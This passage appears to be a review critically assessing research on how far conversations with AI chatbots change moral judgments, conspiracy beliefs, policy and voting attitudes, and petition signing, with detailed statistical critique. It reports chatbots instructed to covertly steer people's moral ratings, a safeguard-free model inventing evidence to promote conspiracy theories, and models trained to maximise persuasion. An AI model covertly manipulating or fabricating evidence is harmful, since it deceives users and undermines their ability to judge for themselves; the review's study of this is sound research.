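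The policies may also have overlapped with the dilemmas. The standard set of ten dilemma pairs includes cases about abortion, vaccination and torture. If Lyu and colleagues used that set, participants had just discussed abortion and vaccination with a chatbot, the two policies with the largest indirect effects on agreement. A change in views on abortion would then be fairly ordinary persuasion on that topic, not a sign that a change in principle had spread to politics.

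The abortion pair is also a problem for the method. In *Social class and moral judgment*, Tutic, Haiser and Krumpal (2024) quote the congruent version, in which a young woman who hasn't finished school and has no income asks a surgeon for an abortion. The method requires both rules and outcomes to count against performing it, but many people evidently disagree. In *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, 78.5% of participants judged the abortion appropriate, and the researchers dropped the pair from their analysis. Because someone who sees nothing wrong with abortion gets a lower D for saying so, the scoring itself links D to views on abortion.

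The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on people's views on any policy. Lyu and colleagues explain this by pointing out that people who care more about outcomes can still disagree about what the outcomes will be. That seems plausible, since it's much harder to work out the consequences of legalising prostitution than to compare one death with five. But we would see the same result if the chatbot had changed only how people answer dilemmas.

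### Five minutes on everyday wrongs

Teng and colleagues studied milder cases and shorter conversations. They had 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong judge eight acts. These included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful, and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Participants rated each act, spoke with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. The conversation was about the act in four of the eight rounds and about a neutral topic in the other four.

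The researchers told the chatbot to present itself as a neutral ethics coach and never to reveal that it was steering the person. To argue for leniency, it brought up motives, pressure from the situation and whether the harm could be undone. To argue for strictness, it brought up foreseeable harm and the duties that come with a role. After 14 to 16 days, 47 participants rated the acts again. Only 26 of them had had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued for strictness. The table shows these 47 participants' average ratings on the nine-point scale, where 9 means extremely immoral.

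| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shift towards strictness was 1.25 points, and the shift towards leniency was 0.50 (0.39 among the 26 people who experienced both). A half-point shift is equivalent to every second rating moving by one step. On average, people stayed on the side of the scale where they had started, still considering the acts they had condemned quite wrong and the acts they had excused fairly minor.

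These were also cases in which judgments were likely to shift. Teng and colleagues tested 80 acts on a separate group and chose the eight whose ratings for immorality and confidence were closest to average, partly to leave room for change in both directions. That makes sense for an experiment, but the results may not apply to acts that people feel sure about. The paper describes the results as changes in "core moral judgments", which seems too strong for acts such as making a rude remark about dinner.

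### Did the effect grow?

The raw ratings offer little support for the claim in the paper's abstract that the effect became stronger over the two weeks. Ratings from people whom the chatbot had pushed towards leniency fell another 0.17 points, but ratings after neutral conversations fell by the same amount, so the shift towards leniency relative to the neutral conversations stayed at 0.47 points. Ratings in the strict condition rose another 0.23 points, but this change was far from statistically significant.

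The claim rests on Cohen's d instead. In the main analysis, the reported values rise from 0.735 to 1.038 for leniency and from 1.576 to 2.269 for strictness. But these can't be effect sizes. When researchers measure the same people twice, the test statistic t equals d times the square root of the number of people. With 26 people and a d of 2.269, t would be 11.6 and the p-value would be far below one in a billion, but the paper reports p = 0.008.

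The figures make sense if they are the standard deviations of people's individual changes, which some statistics programs print next to d. The strict ratings had risen by 1.48 points at the follow-up. Dividing that by 2.269 gives a d of 0.65, and the corresponding p-value is 0.008 after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. Both match the reported results, and the other values in the analysis also fit almost exactly.

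If so, the correct d fell from about 0.79 to 0.65 for strictness and from about 0.54 to 0.51 for leniency. Over the two weeks, the changes varied more from person to person, but the average effect did not increase.

### Would the ratings have changed anyway?

Regression to the mean is a more serious problem. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so regression alone would move ratings in the direction the chatbot argued for.

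Troy (2020), in *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, shows that the size of this effect depends on the correlation r between the two measurements. If the average and the spread stay the same, then:

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

This makes it possible to estimate how much the ratings in Teng and colleagues' study would have changed if nobody had talked to a chatbot. The first ratings averaged about 6, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's correlation of 0.66 can stand in for r. The cases in which the chatbot argued for leniency started at about 7.5, so their expected second rating is 6 + 0.66 × 1.5, or about 7.0. The expected fall is therefore 0.5 points, compared with the 0.67 points that Teng and colleagues found after two weeks. The cases in which the chatbot argued for strictness started at about 3.2, so their expected rise is about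 0.95 points, compared with the 1.48 points that the study found.

This is only a rough estimate, because the correlation comes from different people judging sacrificial dilemmas on a different scale. But it suggests that regression could account for most of the change at the follow-up.

It probably explains much less of the immediate change. People rate an act more consistently after five minutes than after a week, if only because they remember what they said. Teng and colleagues compared the immediate changes with those for neutral-round acts that had similarly high or low first ratings. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045), so the chatbot does seem to have changed people's ratings at the time.

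In the same check two weeks later, the high neutral-round ratings had fallen too (p = 0.005), while ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about where they had been just after the conversation. The chatbot's effect is the gap between these two sets of ratings, and it had become significantly smaller (p = 0.033), although Teng and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that persuasion lasted.

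Suppose both sets of ratings start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers one set to 7.0, and it drifts to 6.8 over the next two weeks. The other set is at 7.4 after a neutral conversation and drifts to 7.0 over the same period. The chatbot's effect has then halved, from 0.4 points to 0.2, even though the ratings in the chatbot group never went back up.

The real retention may be higher or lower than this. Teng and colleagues compared the first ratings with the immediate ones, and the immediate ones with the follow-up. They didn't report how the first ratings for the matched acts compared with the follow-up, or the averages needed to work it out.

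For strictness, the matched comparison at the follow-up included only about 19 people. The gap seemed to narrow here too, but not significantly. It was larger to begin with, so some of it is more likely to have survived.

The paper's overall measure of persuasion has the same problem. It divides each change by the first rating. For conversations about the act, a change in the chatbot's direction counts as positive. For neutral conversations, an increase counts as positive and a decrease as negative. Drift towards the middle therefore always counts as persuasion in conversations about the act but partly cancels out in neutral ones.

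If a rating of 8 drifted down to 7 and a rating of 3 drifted up to 4 without any persuasion, the changes would count as 0.125 and 0.333 in the treated rounds, averaging 0.23. In the neutral rounds, they would count as −0.125 and 0.333, averaging 0.10. The difference of about 0.13 would look like an effect of the chatbot. Teng and colleagues also found a difference of about 0.13 at the follow-up (p = 0.043).

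Randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for leniency or strictness would have solved this problem. Among people who first gave a rating of 8, half would have heard each side. Regression to the mean would have lowered both halves' ratings equally, so any difference between them would have had to come from the conversations.

Random assignment would also deal with another possible explanation, that people changed their judgments because they spent five minutes thinking about the act and not because of the chatbot's arguments. In the neutral rounds, people talked about cats and dogs, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Someone who has called an act extremely immoral might judge it less harshly after thinking it over with anyone, or alone.

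### Punishment and awareness

Participants also rated how severely the person in each story should be punished. If they had really come to see the acts as more or less wrong, these ratings would probably have moved too. Just after the conversations, the ratings had shifted only slightly in the chatbot's direction by the overall measure, and two weeks later they did not differ detectably from those in the neutral rounds (p = 0.62).

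When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings didn't change significantly at either point. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 just after the conversation and to 4.25 at the follow-up, but only the total increase by the follow-up was significant. Regression to the mean is a more natural explanation than persuasion that started working only after the conversation, since people who first saw an act as harmless presumably also gave it unusually low punishment ratings. But with only 26 people, the study could have missed a real immediate effect.

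Teng and colleagues point out that they told the chatbot to change immorality ratings, not punishment, and that psychologists regard punishment as a separate judgment. A person can think nepotism is worse than they had realised without wanting the manager to lose his job. Still, the result gives little reason to think the conversations changed much beyond the immorality rating people had just been discussing.

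Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing or likeable than the neutral one. This doesn't follow, since a person can notice that a chatbot keeps defending the manager and still find it only moderately convincing. The researchers could have asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

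They also suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from other people, since an earlier study found that conformity to others' opinions disappears within about three days. But their experiment had no human persuaders, and going along with a group's opinion is different from discussing a case for five minutes. A fair comparison would have people and chatbots each try to persuade participants about the same acts.

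No other team seems to have published a replication or critique of either study. The most useful replication would keep Lyu and colleagues' random assignment, add a group that discusses the dilemmas with a chatbot that takes no side, and include new dilemmas at the follow-up.

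## Why do beliefs changed by AI dialogue last?

The best evidence that talking to an AI can change someone's mind for months comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. Their belief fell by about 20%, and two months later it hadn't measurably recovered. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories satisfy emotional needs, such as control or certainty, which would make believers hard to persuade with evidence.

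The change in belief seems to depend on facts that counter a person's own reasons for the original belief. Moral arguments can include such evidence when the disagreement is about facts, but much less so when it is about values, so a changed moral attitude may not last as long.

### Two months later

Participants described a theory and their evidence for it in their own words. The AI condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The main analysis included only people who started on the believing side of the scale. The researchers randomly assigned them either to three rounds of debate about the theory or to a control conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. In the debates, the AI received the person's explanation as its first message, so it could respond to their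 particular evidence.

Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. A 20% fall takes someone from 80% confident to about 64% confident. In the first study, 27% of people who debated their theory ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group.

Only the first study had follow-ups, after 10 days and two months. Average belief at two months differed by 0.03 points from belief right after the conversation, with an uncertainty range of about 2.3 points either way. Even if the 14% of people who dropped out had returned to their original beliefs, the paper's estimate of the effect would still be 12.7 points.

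However, the effect could still have shrunk if regression to the mean lowered the control group's ratings, since the researchers had selected people for believing a theory.

Compared with the control group, the debates also had a lasting effect on belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. Participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories. For the ones they already believed, ratings fell by 9.4 points after a debate about their chosen theory and by 3.3 points after a control conversation about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters. Talking about firefighters shouldn't make anyone doubt a conspiracy theory, so the 3.3-point fall is probably regression to the mean. The gap between the groups was about 6 points, and it was still 5.3 points two months later (with a range of 2.3 to 8.4).

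In June 2026 the journal Science issued a warning about the paper, and Phelan summarised the warning in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers reported the problems themselves, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two separate experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, which reduce the main sample from 2,190 believers to 2,044, but the fall of about 20% and the two-month result still hold.

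The participants were paid American survey-takers, and few were probably activists who organise their lives around a theory. The effect was also smaller for people who cared more about their theory. Belief fell by only 5.8 points among those who called it extremely important to their worldview.

### Antisemitic theories and breaking news

In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans for *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Each believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Debating the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to a conversation about working from home. The drop was about as large as for ordinary conspiracy theories, although antisemitic ones should be harder to debunk because many are centuries old and bound up with prejudice.

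Average belief in the treated group was 82.3 before the debate, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 five to six weeks later, so 80% of the drop remained. But belief in the control group had also dropped by then, so the debate's effect relative to the control group had shrunk by more than the treated group's ratings alone suggest.

Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect remained, but this figure is a regression coefficient, not a retention rate. It measures how strongly each person's immediate change predicts their change a month later, after adjusting for their first rating.

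But such a coefficient can be well above zero even if the chatbot persuaded nobody. If someone's first rating is too high by chance, regression to the mean will probably lower both later ones, so it will look as if they changed their mind and the change lasted. If all three ratings have the same spread and the same correlation r with each other, the coefficient without any persuasion is r / (1 + r). With Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's correlation of 0.66, that would be 0.40.

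Careless second ratings can also pull the coefficient below 1 even when an effect has lasted completely, so 49% could be too high or too low. A direct comparison of the groups at the follow-up found a significant effect on belief, so some of the change lasted, but it's hard to say how much.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, tested theories that were only days old. The researchers recruited people soon after a gunman shot Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. In both cases, debating a chatbot lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points compared with talking about cats and dogs.

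The follow-ups covered different events, so they can't show whether the original change lasted. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught another gunman on his property. People who had debated their theory about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But only 270 believers returned, and the researchers hadn't registered the analysis in advance.

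The Kirk follow-up was preregistered and larger, with 872 people. The earlier debate had no detectable effect on their conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but that difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. These results only weakly support the plausible idea that one debate makes people more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general.

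### Taking away the facts

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested which parts of the debate matter by changing them one at a time, with 1,297 people and eight versions of the chatbot. Belief still fell when the chatbot said it wanted to change people's minds, when it gave short answers, and when it supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Only the version that tried to persuade people without giving any counterevidence had no detectable effect.

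Whether the speaker is an AI or a human seems to matter less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) that the debates also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human. A separate Dutch and German team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI.

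Facts in general aren't enough either. After the Trump and Kirk shootings, Costello, Rabb and colleagues gave some participants a list of 15 checked facts about the event instead of a debate. The list lowered their belief in their own theories by only about 1 point more than the chat about pets did.

One likely reason is that a chatbot can tailor its arguments to each person's evidence, which often differs even among believers in the same theory. When Rabb and colleagues asked people why they believed the Great Replacement theory, which alleges a plot to replace white populations, 60% of the claims were unique to one participant. A fixed list can't anticipate all of these claims, but a chatbot can ask people for theirs and respond to them. The debates also took more of people's time and attention than the list, so tailoring may not explain the whole difference.

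The Trump experiment also complicates the explanation. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the chatbot had few facts to offer. It relied less on evidence than in debates about established theories, and more on asking questions, recommending credible sources and warning against firm conclusions so early. The effect was roughly half as large as for those theories, though the studies used different models and participants. Pointing out that a belief lacks support can apparently weaken it even when nobody can prove it false.

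The counterevidence also doesn't need to be true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans, across four studies, to choose a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards promoted the theories about as effectively.

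When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points when assigned to argue against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when assigned to promote one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and often argued against the theory instead. But the rise was also smaller in the conversations where it did as instructed. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14.

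People respond to what looks like evidence, and they can't easily check it during a conversation. It is unknown whether false beliefs last as long as corrected ones, because the researchers couldn't ethically leave people misled. A second chatbot rebutted the false claims straight away. In the first study, the rebuttal lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than when they started. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

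This is a reason to doubt that changes produced by evidence always last. They may last only until someone presents better evidence for the other side. If a chatbot talks someone out of a 9/11 theory, they can look it up and will mostly find support for their new view.

It's also hard to test whether evidence makes a change last. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that people thought the arguments through and adopted them as their own, and psychologists generally expect such changes to outlast those that come from trusting a speaker or reacting emotionally. But their main reason for suggesting this is that the change lasted and spread to other theories. A proper test would compare this change with an equally large one produced without evidence, but the chatbot that gave no counterevidence produced no change to follow up.

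### Would a moral attitude change for as long?

One reason to expect moral shifts to last similarly long is that many moral disagreements are partly factual. Someone may see nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive because they think lobsters feel no pain. If a chatbot convinces them otherwise, their old moral judgment has little to support it for as long as they keep the new belief.

Rabb and colleagues came close to testing this, because they measured how favourably people felt towards Jews as well as whether they believed the theories. The chatbot's task was only to debunk the theory, but attitudes among the 266 people who started out unfavourable improved by 7.3 points relative to the control group. Correcting a factual belief can therefore change a morally important attitude.

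But across all participants, belief fell by 13 points while attitudes improved by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. Attitudes may have barely moved because most people already felt fairly favourable, or because many people's attitudes didn't depend on the theory. In the Kirk experiment, support for political violence was about 12 out of 100 whether people had debated their theory or talked about pets, though there wasn't much room for it to fall.

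There is also no good evidence that the improved attitudes lasted. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 53% of the improvement remained after a month, but they used the same kind of regression as for beliefs. When they compared the groups directly, they found no significant difference in attitudes among people who had started out unfavourable. There were so few of these people that the comparison could have missed an effect half the original size, so it isn't evidence that the improvement disappeared either.

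A chatbot can also argue about values without new facts, by showing people that their views conflict. Suppose someone condemns eating dogs because dogs are intelligent, but eats pork. If the chatbot points out that pigs are intelligent too, the person has a conflict that remains after the conversation ends. This works somewhat like counterevidence, but it leaves them much more choice about how to respond than, for example, evidence that lobsters feel pain. They can resolve the conflict by giving up pork, accepting dog meat, or deciding that intelligence was never the reason.

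This is also why the failure of the chatbot that gave no counterevidence doesn't show that moral persuasion must fail. An argument about what happened on 9/11 is a bad one if it mentions no evidence, but a good argument about whether loyalty to family can excuse unfairness may not need any new evidence. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots mostly reasoned about principles, and some of their effect remained two weeks later, although people were answering the same dilemmas again.

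Changes in moral attitudes may be less durable than changes in factual beliefs, mainly because a moral argument often leaves the opposing reasons intact. If a chatbot explains that steel loses much of its strength well before it melts, a conspiracy believer who accepts this can no longer treat a fire too cool to melt steel as evidence of a bomb. But if a chatbot cites family pressure to defend a manager who promoted an incompetent relative, it hasn't refuted the objection that better candidates lost out. Someone persuaded by this defense has only given family pressure more weight for a while. Two weeks later, they may have forgotten it, and the promotion will seem as unfair as it did before.

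People may also be more invested in their moral views. AI dialogue had a weak effect on people who considered their conspiracy theory extremely important, which suggests that a deeply held moral conviction would also be hard to change. But we can't infer from this how quickly a change would fade.

On political questions, they can also easily dismiss the chatbot as biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people were less likely to find a model persuasive after a strong warning that it was politically biased (d = −0.31). That experiment was about factual misconceptions. The accusation should be even harder to answer in a disagreement about values, because the chatbot can't point to a neutral source that settles the matter.

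Finally, people who change a moral view are likely to hear more disagreement afterwards than people who correct a factual belief. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory moves towards the view found in most reliable sources, but someone who changes their mind about euthanasia will keep meeting thoughtful people on both sides, and perhaps a family or church that disagrees with the new view. If the new view lasts, it may be because the people around them happen to share it, and the chatbot's argument may have had little effect.

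## How far does AI move attitudes to public policy?

Attitudes to public policy usually mix factual and moral beliefs. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on these attitudes with far more people than they have on moral judgments. In the largest study, talking for about nine minutes to an AI instructed to persuade moved people's attitudes by 9 points on average, and roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month.

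The implications for morality are less clear because the studies don't separate moral issues from technical ones. In later experiments, the chatbots that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most people to act.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. One of the 707 statements was that the UK should take citizenship away from minors who leave to join groups like Islamic State, and another was that it should invest in high-speed rail rather than local transport. The control group chatted about neutral topics such as iPhones. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but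 the average conversation lasted seven.

The chatbots moved attitudes by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. Regression to the mean shouldn't explain the larger shift, since the control group also included people who disagreed. But people who disagree have more room to move.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. How developers modify a model after this initial training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although they were probably the same size.

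The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would move someone's attitude. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Without this method, two open models moved attitudes by 7.3 points and commercial models by 9.8. The method added 2.3 points for the open models but only 0.6 for the commercial ones. At best, such training made a model 51% more persuasive. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no measurable difference.

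Giving chatbots personal information made them only slightly more persuasive. Some chatbots received a person's initial rating and their reasons for it, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. But even the chatbots without this information could respond to what people wrote during the conversation, so the result is compatible with the idea that debates about conspiracy theories work partly because the chatbot answers each person's own evidence.

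Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the combined effect of the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The average effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

### Facts, moral appeals and false claims

Each chatbot received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Chatbots given the simplest instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.3 points. Those instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people the most, by 10.6 points, or 27% more than with the simplest instruction.

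An approach called moral reframing did significantly worse than the simple instruction. The chatbot asked which values mattered to the person, such as fairness or loyalty, and argued that the policy served those values. This is the closest the study came to comparing moral arguments with factual ones, but other factors may explain the result. A chatbot that starts by asking about someone's values has less time to argue, and an instruction to listen first and argue later also did worse than the simple one. People may also find an appeal to their values less convincing from a machine than from a person.

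Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information chatbots give explains much of the difference in how persuasive they are. They had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, and found instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested.

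The researchers assigned the chatbot's instructions at random, so the people who heard more claims weren't easier to persuade to begin with. But an instruction to use evidence probably also changes a chatbot's tone and how it organises its arguments. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.77, with an uncertainty range from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

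Many of the claims were also wrong. Another AI model checked them online and rated 81% as more accurate than inaccurate. Its ratings closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made far more claims, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations averaged 22.5 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

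False claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly rather than the reason the chatbots persuade. The researchers told one model to invent evidence whenever that would help, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

### A month later

A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again. The table shows the effects of GPT-4o compared with control groups, in points, among people who answered both times.

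| What people received | Just after | A month later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation on one of ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation on one of a wider set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| 200-word written message on one of ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

These are direct comparisons between randomly assigned groups, so they are better evidence of retention than estimates based on individual changes. The later effects are also clearly above zero.

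The researchers reported that, just after the experiment, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, a newer model they tested later. (The first figure may be too low, since GPT-4o's lead of 2.9 points over a message worth 6.1 points would be 48%.) A month later, GPT-4o's lead had shrunk to about 0.2 points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.019). The true lead could still be a point or two, but most of the extra persuasion from conversation seems to have been temporary.

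Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) didn't find a clear advantage for conversation even at the start. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their studies were smaller, so they could have missed a difference of a few points.

The follow-up also suggests that changes based on evidence don't always last. Facts seem to drive persuasion about both policies and conspiracy theories, but about 60% of the effect on policy attitudes faded within a month, while the drop in conspiracy belief showed no measurable fading after two. This may be because a fact about policy, like a moral argument, often leaves the opposing reasons intact. Someone who accepts that cutting carbon emissions would create jobs may still worry about the price of heating.

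Hackenburg and colleagues followed up only people who had received the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they could not tell whether the extra points from the most persuasive combinations would last a month or fade as the advantage of conversation did.

### Elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade people about three national elections and a state vote on psychedelic drugs (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In the American election experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), then talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

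After the conversations, people who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked with the pro-Harris one (range 2.0 to 3.7). The two chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so the effect of each was probably nearer 1.5 points. Press reports gave different figures, partly because they described different groups. Scientific American reported an overall shift of a couple of percentage points, while 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reported 3.9 points, but only for likely Trump voters who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot.

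*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so even a small shift in attitudes is large by the standards of election campaigns.

The gap between opposing chatbots was much larger in the 2025 elections in Canada (10.0 points) and Poland (9.9 points). When Lin and colleagues barred some chatbots from using facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Because the researchers removed the facts deliberately, this is stronger evidence that facts matter than a count of claims would be.

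People may also respond less to new information about a subject they already know well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Most Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, which may be why a few more facts hardly moved them.

More than a month after the American experiment, Lin and colleagues surveyed the participants again and estimated that about a third of the effect remained. Vargiu and Nai take this as evidence that the shifts weren't just fluctuations in people's answers. But the estimate has the same weakness as Rabb and colleagues' estimate in their study of antisemitic conspiracy theories, because it comes from the same kind of regression.

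Lin and colleagues tested this method on simulated data, and on average it gave the right answer. But the simulated ratings changed only because of persuasion, without the chance variation that causes the problem in real ratings.

A direct comparison of the two groups gives an estimate that 26% of the effect remained. That is less than one point, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. The effect on people's stated intention to vote for Harris was almost unchanged at 3 percentage points, but the effect on their stated intention to vote for Trump had disappeared. The true share of the effect that remained could be a third, but this experiment is too imprecise to establish that.

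### A vote on psychedelic drugs

In 2024, Massachusetts voted on whether to legalise and regulate some psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues had chatbots discuss the measure with about 500 people. Strong opponents talked to a chatbot that argued for the measure, and strong supporters talked to one that argued against it. The researchers compared both groups with people who had a control conversation. They randomly assigned people with weaker views to a chatbot that argued for or against the measure.

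The table shows the effects in points. The middle column is the gap between people who heard opposing arguments, not the effect of one chatbot.

| Support for | Strong opponents (99 people) | People in between (193) | Strong supporters (about 209) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ballot measure | +14.8 | 22.7 | −5.6 |
| Legalising psychedelics | +17.2 | 16.1 | −5.1 |
| Legalising drugs in general | +7.6 | 8.9 | −4.1 |
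| Legalising synthetic drugs | +3.1 | 5.3 | −3.0 |
| Legalising cannabis | −1.3 | 2.6 | +1.7 |

These effects are large for a few minutes of conversation, but the groups are small and the estimates are imprecise. Among strong opponents, the effect on support for the measure could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

The last three rows test whether persuasion on one question spreads to related ones. Among people in between, views on legalising drugs in general moved about half as much as views on legalising psychedelics. But psychedelics are drugs, so people could answer the general question differently after changing their minds only about psychedelics.

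Synthetic drugs and cannabis are better tests. Among people in between, attitudes to synthetic drugs moved by 5.3 points, a shift unlikely to be due to chance. No group's views on cannabis changed measurably, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. If the chatbots had changed a general principle, such as how far the state should control what people put in their own bodies, views on cannabis should probably have moved too. Lin and colleagues report a follow-up only for the American candidate experiment, so it's unknown how long any of these effects lasted.

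### From attitudes to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from people in the UK. Chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, such as one to end the suffering of mother pigs and one to let asylum seekers work. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked about a neutral topic, such as recycling, and then had the same chance to sign.

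The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They increased donations in the first experiment, but only by an average of 8 pence per person. The control group never discussed the cause, so some of these increases may come just from learning about it, which people might also have done by reading a leaflet.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested strategies meant to prompt action, such as helping people plan when and how they would sign, or getting them to imagine regretting it if they didn't. These strategies can't explain all of the larger effect, because an instruction to give information about the issue, used in both experiments, also raised signing by more the second time (16 percentage points, up from 12).

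The chatbot also changed attitudes. In the second experiment, it raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations, or about 4 points if ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. But the effect each version of the chatbot had on attitudes was only weakly related to its effect on signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

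These correlations compare versions of the chatbot rather than people, so people whose attitudes changed may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also very imprecise. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 with 15 versions, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 with eight.

Information affected attitudes and petition signing differently. In the first experiment, instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue raised support for the petitions nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but it didn't produce more signatures. In the second, giving information was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. A chatbot that could use every strategy raised signing by 23.7 percentage points.

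The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense because people who already agree need only a reason to act.

This is a problem for anyone who infers moral change from survey answers. Suppose a chatbot discusses pig farming with two people. One sees little wrong with keeping sows in small crates. Her support for a ban rises from 30 to 40, but she goes on buying the same pork and does nothing else differently. The other has always thought the crates are cruel. His support stays at 90 and his moral view doesn't change, but he signs the petition. A survey would show a change only in her, while a count of signatures would show a change only in him.

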